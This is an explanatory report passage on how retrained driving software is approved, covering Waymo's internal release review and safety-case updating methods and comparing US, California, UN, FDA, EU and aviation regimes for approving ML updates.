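Waymo's overall record is strong. In December 2025, the company claimed its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR noted that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer. By November 2026, Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 95 per cent. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the fleet there had grown and the rate per million miles was falling.

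Critics point to particular dangers that these averages can hide. Infobae reported that unions representing transport and road workers warn about driverless cars near maintenance crews. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that the California Teamsters want the state to revoke Waymo's licence. The averages can't show that the latest release is safe beside a school bus or a road crew, because they combine many software versions and those situations make up a tiny share of the miles.

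Waymo also stresses that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury. Eleven incidents are too few to be reassuring, because even if each had a 24 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none ($0.76^{11}\approx0.05$). The cars often entered in groups, so the incidents weren't independent and the evidence is even weaker. A fleet can injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do and still have a fault that endangers road workers.

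### Returning to the freeway

In late November 2026, California's ban was still in force and Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes. The state will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reported that the company may run them outside California.

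Those tests could take months if the cars simply drive around. The fleet had 11 incidents in 40 days, or about one every 3.6 days. With unchanged software, a test fleet that covered a tenth of the freeway miles would average one every 36 days. It would need about 109 days without an incident to give 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Waymo can gather evidence faster by sending test cars to construction sites on purpose, but its staff will already know about most of those closures.

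## Who approves an update, and on what grounds

When California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, state officials took over a decision that the company usually makes alone. Waymo's staff approve each new software release, and US federal law doesn't require outside approval before the cars install it. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and, in much of the world, cars have more say over changes, but they differ on which changes need their approval.

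### Waymo's release review

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to review a candidate update. Some concern the engineering work behind it, such as whether staff have completed the hazard analyses, dealt with reported bugs and assessed the risk of a cyberattack. Others concern how the car is likely to drive, such as how often it stops where it shouldn't, whether it follows traffic law and how it behaves near pedestrians and cyclists. According to Waymo, new service areas and new vehicle models go through the same review.

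Predicted collision risk is the criterion most relevant to a retrained predictive model. Waymo estimates how many collisions per million miles the candidate would have at each level of severity, using collisions and near misses from testing and past service along with simulations of how such events could have gone. Reviewers compare this estimate with a crash rate for human drivers, adjusted to make the comparison fair. They also compare the candidate with earlier releases, relate any change to particular engineering work, and examine the car's behavior in specific kinds of interaction.

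A candidate model can perform better than human drivers but worse than an earlier release. Suppose that human drivers would have 4 collisions per million miles, the deployed model 0.8 and the candidate 1.0. The candidate would have 75 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers but 25 per cent more than the deployed model, or about 20 more a year for a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week. Favarò and colleagues look for evidence of continuous improvement but give no rule for a candidate like this.

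Another criterion is how well the car avoids collisions that other road users provoke. In each simulated conflict, Waymo compares the car with a reference driver, such as its model of a sober person watching the road. It then scores the scenarios in groups, each with its own minimum score. Within a group, a gain in one scenario can offset a loss in another, so reviewers still need the list of lost cases from the regression tests.

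The paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators have to agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum values. That order is reasonable for an industry standard, but without numerical targets, outsiders cannot tell whether a release passed easily or narrowly, or whether Waymo relaxed a target to let it through.

Three groups inside the company share the decision. Each criterion has an owner, a specialist who runs the method, recommends a target and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and makes the final decision afterward.

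The Board can also approve a release with limits. It can slow the rollout, exclude conditions such as denser fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, or divide the miles unevenly between cities. A mileage cap limits the harm from a fault that nobody has found yet. If a candidate has a fault that appears on average once per million miles, a cap of 500,000 miles keeps the expected number of occurrences to 0.5.

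The Board weighs the twelve results together without a formula because, according to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo can't yet add up risks from such different sources. One missed target rarely decides the outcome, though they say single events have blocked releases in the past. This approach lets the Board use its judgement, but it also makes it easier to excuse a bad result when the company badly wants a release. As a safeguard, the staff who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, and another reviewer checks their work, but all of them work for Waymo.

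The August 2025 release that caused cars to pass stopped school buses presumably went through this review, since the process Favarò and colleagues describe had been in use for several years. One criterion covers traffic law and can include the share of encounters in which the car obeys a particular rule. Waymo has not said whether its tests left out the case in which the software determined that the car was blocking the bus, or included it and the results didn't stop the release.

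### What an update does to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the evidence describes one version of the system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, warns that developers can't assume this evidence is still valid after a material change. It is hard to tell in advance whether retraining will make a material change. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) point out that even a small change in the training data can affect a model unpredictably, so, they say, current practice would require a full new assessment and a new safety case after every retraining.

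Some of that work would be wasted, because an update doesn't affect every claim equally. The table shows how retraining a model on towed vehicles might affect a safety case.

| Claim | Does it survive? | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes can stop the car from 40 mph within a certain distance | Yes, if the hardware and control software stay the same | None |
| The labels on the old recordings are accurate | Yes | Audit the new labels |
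| The training data represent the ODD | In part | Check the balance of the new mix |
| Forecast errors at roundabouts are below a limit | No | Rerun the tests on all the old contexts |
| The novelty detector catches unfamiliar scenes | No, if it uses the model's features | Reset its threshold and test it again |
| The fleet has driven 100 million miles with few serious failures | Only for the old version | Show why the record still applies |

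Picardi and colleagues propose a systematic way to do this, which they call transfer assurance. It builds on AMLAS, their earlier procedure for writing a safety case for a learned component. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the component's role to checking it inside the complete system. In transfer assurance, developers complete all six stages for the first version of the model, then repeat only the affected parts after a change.

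The method relies on monitors that developers derive from the assumptions in the safety case. In one of the paper's examples, an object classifier has an accuracy of 0.87, and the developers assume that the system will meet a certain class of object once every ten hours. The classifier would then misclassify such an object about once every 77 hours. If the objects start to appear every five hours, the errors double to about one every 38 hours, although the model hasn't changed. A monitor that counts these objects can show when the safety case's assumptions no longer hold. However, the monitor in this example counts the classifier's own detections, so it would miss an increase in objects that the classifier fails to recognise.

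When a monitor raises an alarm or developers decide to improve the model, people assess which parts of the safety case the change affects. Picardi and colleagues don't expect this assessment to be automated. Retraining may not be necessary, since an operator can instead prohibit operation in the new conditions and narrow the safety case to match. If developers retrain, they choose a training method that limits how much they must recheck. For example, they might freeze most of the network so that they don't have to recheck the frozen parts or the historical data. They then update the safety case and the monitors, because the new version may depend on new assumptions.

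Claims about a model's behaviour need new tests after an update, however little of the model has changed. Freezing part of the network is a risky reason to skip checks on old data. In *ContinualDrive*, the updates that used only small adapters made Diffusion Planner drive much worse, although its original parameters stayed frozen.

Picardi and colleagues consider only offline retraining and acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly assuring a model that learns incrementally. They also found no guidance on when to collect more data, when to relabel old data and when to restrict the system instead. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, an older survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), had already described how developers can feed data from operation back into the start of the development process to produce a new model. Since then, researchers have explained more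 clearly what an update can invalidate, but they still haven't shown how much of the old evidence a developer can safely keep.

### Approval for particular uses and contexts

Regulators can also limit the damage from a wrong approval by approving a system for fewer uses at a time. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a certificate should list each approved use together with its context, such as delivering parcels by drone in a suburb. Officials and developers would revise the list as they learn more. The paper compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approves a drug for limited uses and widens them as evidence accumulates.

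Testing has three stages. In early-phase testing, developers work in a laboratory or with a mathematical model, often before they have built the system. They specify its components, the contexts it should handle, what counts as success in each, and how much the surroundings may vary. In transitional testing, they put the system in real surroundings under close control and look for situations in which it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system operates within the certificate's limits while people watch for failures and behaviour users don't want. If a result surprises the developers at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one.

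The paper illustrates the early phase with a delivery drone that shares an area with a delivery robot on the ground. If the drone loses its radio connection, it must land where it is. It causes an incident if it lands on the robot's position. The researchers divide the area into a grid and write the goal as

$$\neg\,\text{Crash}\;\;\mathsf{U}\;\;\text{Goal}$$

which means that no crash happens before the drone reaches its goal. The model has two unknowns, the probability $p_1$ of losing the connection and the probability $p_2$ of getting it back. For given values, software finds the flight plan with the highest probability of success.

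At first the designers know little about the two probabilities, so they assume they are equal, which gives the drone a success rate of at least about 93 per cent. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, the designers use the model to recalculate the results for each combination of values. They might then certify the drone only where $p_1$ is between 0 and 0.15. The suburb might meet this limit, but flying in the city might require more signal towers or a better radio on the drone.

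Both figures are only illustrations. A real delivery service couldn't accept failure in up to 7 per cent of its flights. If $p_1$ applies to every move on the grid, a drone at the limit of 0.15 would have a 20 per cent chance of making ten moves without losing its connection ($0.85^{10}\approx0.20$). Most of these forced landings would be harmless because the robot would be elsewhere. The researchers also show that no limit is needed if the surroundings change so that the drone can land on roofs the robot can't reach. A safe flight plan then exists whatever the two probabilities are, although the drone may have to wait so long that battery life becomes a concern.

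With a certificate of this kind, a regulator could approve a retrained predictive model for city streets while evidence for freeways was still lacking. Its value depends on whether officials can recognise the relevant contexts. A drone operator can measure how often the radio fails in a district, but a certificate for ordinary city streets, like an ODD, would have covered the towed pickup in Phoenix without anyone noticing. Bakirtzis and colleagues call their mathematical model a partial proof of safety, which testing has to supplement.

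### When the law requires new approval

The main rules differ in what triggers a new approval:

| Rules | Which changes need approval | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | None in advance | In force |
| California driverless permits | Changes to the permitted operating conditions | New version adopted in April 2026 |
| UN Regulation 156 on software updates | Updates that affect a type-approved system | In force since 2021 |
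| New UN regulation on automated driving | Probably changes to the approved driving system | Not yet in force |
| US Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Substantially different versions, with retesting after any change | Version of January 2023 |
| EU and US aircraft certification | Major changes | In force, with AI guidance still developing |
| FDA rules on medical devices | Significant changes outside an authorised plan | In force |
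| EU AI Act | "Substantial modifications" of high-risk systems | High-risk duties not yet in effect |

### American cars

US manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards tests how well a driverless car predicts traffic, so a company can retrain its model and install it without asking NHTSA. If the company finds a safety defect, it must report it within five working days and correct it free of charge. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, but it doesn't approve the correction before the company installs it. The agency can therefore act on a bad update only once there is evidence of a defect, which for a rare fault usually means after several incidents.

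California also requires a permit. Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a company that wants to change the operating conditions in its permit must submit an updated safety case. The safety case, which the legal blog Inside Global Tech singles out as a significant new requirement, must cover the safety of the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations, among other things. The DMV can ask outside experts to review it. The company must also test for 25,000 miles on public roads, or 250,000 for heavy trucks.

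By the rule of three from the previous section, driving 25,000 miles without a failure shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the car fails less than once in about 8,300 miles. Waymo's school-bus citations occurred at a rate of one per 1.2 million miles, so a 25,000-mile test would have had a 2 per cent chance of producing one. The mileage requirement can identify a car that drives badly in general, but the safety case has to provide the evidence against rare faults.

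A retrained model apparently doesn't need an amendment if it stays within the permitted conditions, and Waymo's are very broad. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), they include all types of road, all speed limits, all hours and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road. They already covered towed pickups, stopped school buses and construction zones. The November 2025 approval instead concerned new territory and a new vehicle.

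Under California's rules, a manufacturer must not let a customer's car drive itself on public roads until the car has installed available updates that the manufacturer has validated and released. The manufacturer certifies that it is satisfied from its tests that the vehicles are safe, so the state relies on the company's judgement of the update. If an approved company turns out to be wrong, the DMV can now limit its fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

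A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates the passenger service. It requires a revised passenger safety plan when a change in operations would materially affect the old one. Anyone can protest within 20 days, so local residents have a chance to object that they don't have under federal law. But the plan mostly concerns how the company treats its riders, so a better forecast of towed vehicles is unlikely to change it.

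### Type approval under the UN rules

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156 extends this system to software. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update process. Before each update, it has to determine which vehicles the update suits and whether it affects any system covered by the type approval. If it does, the manufacturer goes back to the approval authority. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasons and installs the update. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or a safe state. Regulation 156 isn't among the UN regulations listed for amendment in June 2026 in a paper from the Council of the EU.

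Regulation 156 works only if another rule defines what the authority has approved. For example, an authority that has approved a car's brakes can compare a new brake controller with the approved design. Until recently, UN rules on automated driving covered little more than keeping a car in its lane on a motorway, so authorities had no general standard of driving in those rules for judging a retrained model.

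The UN's vehicle forum voted for broader rules in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft regulation on 30 July, and it will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notice. UN vehicle regulations normally require the manufacturer to report changes to an approved type, and the authority then decides whether the change requires new tests. If the new regulation works the same way, manufacturers will often have to report retraining the predictive model, because the model is part of the approved driving system.

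A parallel text is meant for countries that don't use type approval, such as the United States. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires manufacturers to manage safety systematically, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after release. Each country has to put the text into national law before it applies there. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the new rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but described them as a beginning, not final proof that the technology works.

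### Weapons and aircraft

US Defense Directive 3000.09 has the clearest rule on regression. Once an autonomous weapon has passed its initial operational tests, the military must test it again after any further change to check that critical safety features haven't got worse. The testers use regression tests, automated where feasible, and look for new operating states created by the change. A new version that differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets may also need another review by senior officials. The directive doesn't state how many cases the new version may fail that the old one handled. The department that wants the weapon also approves it.

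Aviation authorities classify design changes by their effect. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on an aircraft's reliability, operation or other characteristics that matter to airworthiness, and an approved design company can often approve it itself. Other changes are major, and the authority usually has to approve them. A retrained model that helps control a flight would be hard to classify as minor, because the effects of retraining are so unpredictable.

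The authorities have been especially cautious about learning during operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers only models trained offline. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year treats safety assurance for models that stay fixed in service as a different problem from safety assurance for models that continue to learn. Neither document bans research on learning in flight, but a manufacturer would have no established way to certify such a system.

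### Plans approved in advance

A company that retrained the model in software that helps doctors read scans might have needed new FDA clearance each time. In 2022, Congress let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will collect data and retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

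The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system continues to learn in service, changes the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. In this respect, the Act is more permissive about learning during operation than the aviation guidance.

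The rule hardly applies to cars, because most of the Act doesn't apply directly to vehicles and aircraft that already need approval under other EU laws. The European Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. These requirements include risk management, data quality and human oversight, but not the duty to reassess a modified system, which is in another part of the Act. A carmaker in Europe therefore has to check the type-approval rules to find out whether a retrained model needs a new decision.

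### Which method suits a retrained model

A change plan for the towed-pickup problem might allow a company to add recordings of towed vehicles and retrain the model with replay. The retrained model would have to pass a hidden set of towing scenes and every old case that the current model passes and where a failure would hurt someone. It would then be released to 5% of the fleet first. A new sensor or type of road would need a separate application. The plan's main advantage is that the regulator sets the limits before anyone knows the results, so the company can't adjust them to fit a model it likes. The company also doesn't need to file a new application for each fix the plan covers.

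Critics can reply that the most important updates respond to situations nobody foresaw, so a plan written in advance won't cover them. Approving a training method also doesn't guarantee good results, since a single batch of data can ruin the model, as the stationary group did with Diffusion Planner. A plan that specified only the method would have allowed that update, but requiring a closed-loop test as well would probably have stopped it. So the regulator should spend most of its effort on the tests in the plan.

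Case-by-case approval is better suited to unforeseen problems. An independent reviewer can examine the candidate update, ask for a test that the developers didn't think of, and refuse approval. But reviews take time. When Waymo last expanded its California territory before November 2025, the Commission gave its approval 45 days after the DMV. If a correction had to wait that long, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week with the school-bus fault would receive about 11 more citations. Companies might also combine many fixes into one application, which would make it harder to tell which one caused a new failure.

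Supporters of review can answer that the operator should restrict its cars until the update is approved. An operator can keep its cars off freeways, but it can't keep them from encountering tow trucks. Restrictions also don't solve the problem of expertise, since a small agency would depend on the company's own logs and simulator to judge the updated model.

The main arguments for self-certification are that developers know the system best and can fix faults quickly. Cruise corrected its bus-prediction fault within two days, and Tesla began installing a fix for its false braking about a day after the first complaints. Developers also have reason to be careful, because a bad release can lead to a recall, lawsuits and the loss of their permit. Waymo's low overall crash rate suggests that a company can approve its own releases and still operate a fleet that drives more safely than humans.

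But that crash rate provides little evidence about rare situations, and those penalties come only after something has gone wrong. The same company chooses the targets, runs the tests and decides whether the result is good enough. It could make self-certification more credible by publishing its targets and the number of candidates it rejects, but Waymo has published neither.

For routine retraining within an existing ODD, a change plan with strict behavioural tests looks like the best compromise. A wider ODD or a new task justifies a separate review, because the old evidence is less relevant to it and the company can usually wait. This judgement is based on how the methods work, because the regimes cover machines too different for their accident records to show which regime is safest.

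Any such division depends on who classifies the change. Under Regulation 156 and the FDA's rules, the manufacturer makes the first assessment, and Waymo decides which of its updates are "safety-relevant" enough for its own full review. The August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and a company could in good faith have called that an improvement to an existing function. A regulator could instead use a measured trigger, for example by requiring review if the candidate chooses a different path in more than 0.1 per cent of logged miles. That trigger could still miss a change in behaviour beside school buses, because so few of the miles are driven near them, so it would have to apply separately to each context where a mistake could kill someone.
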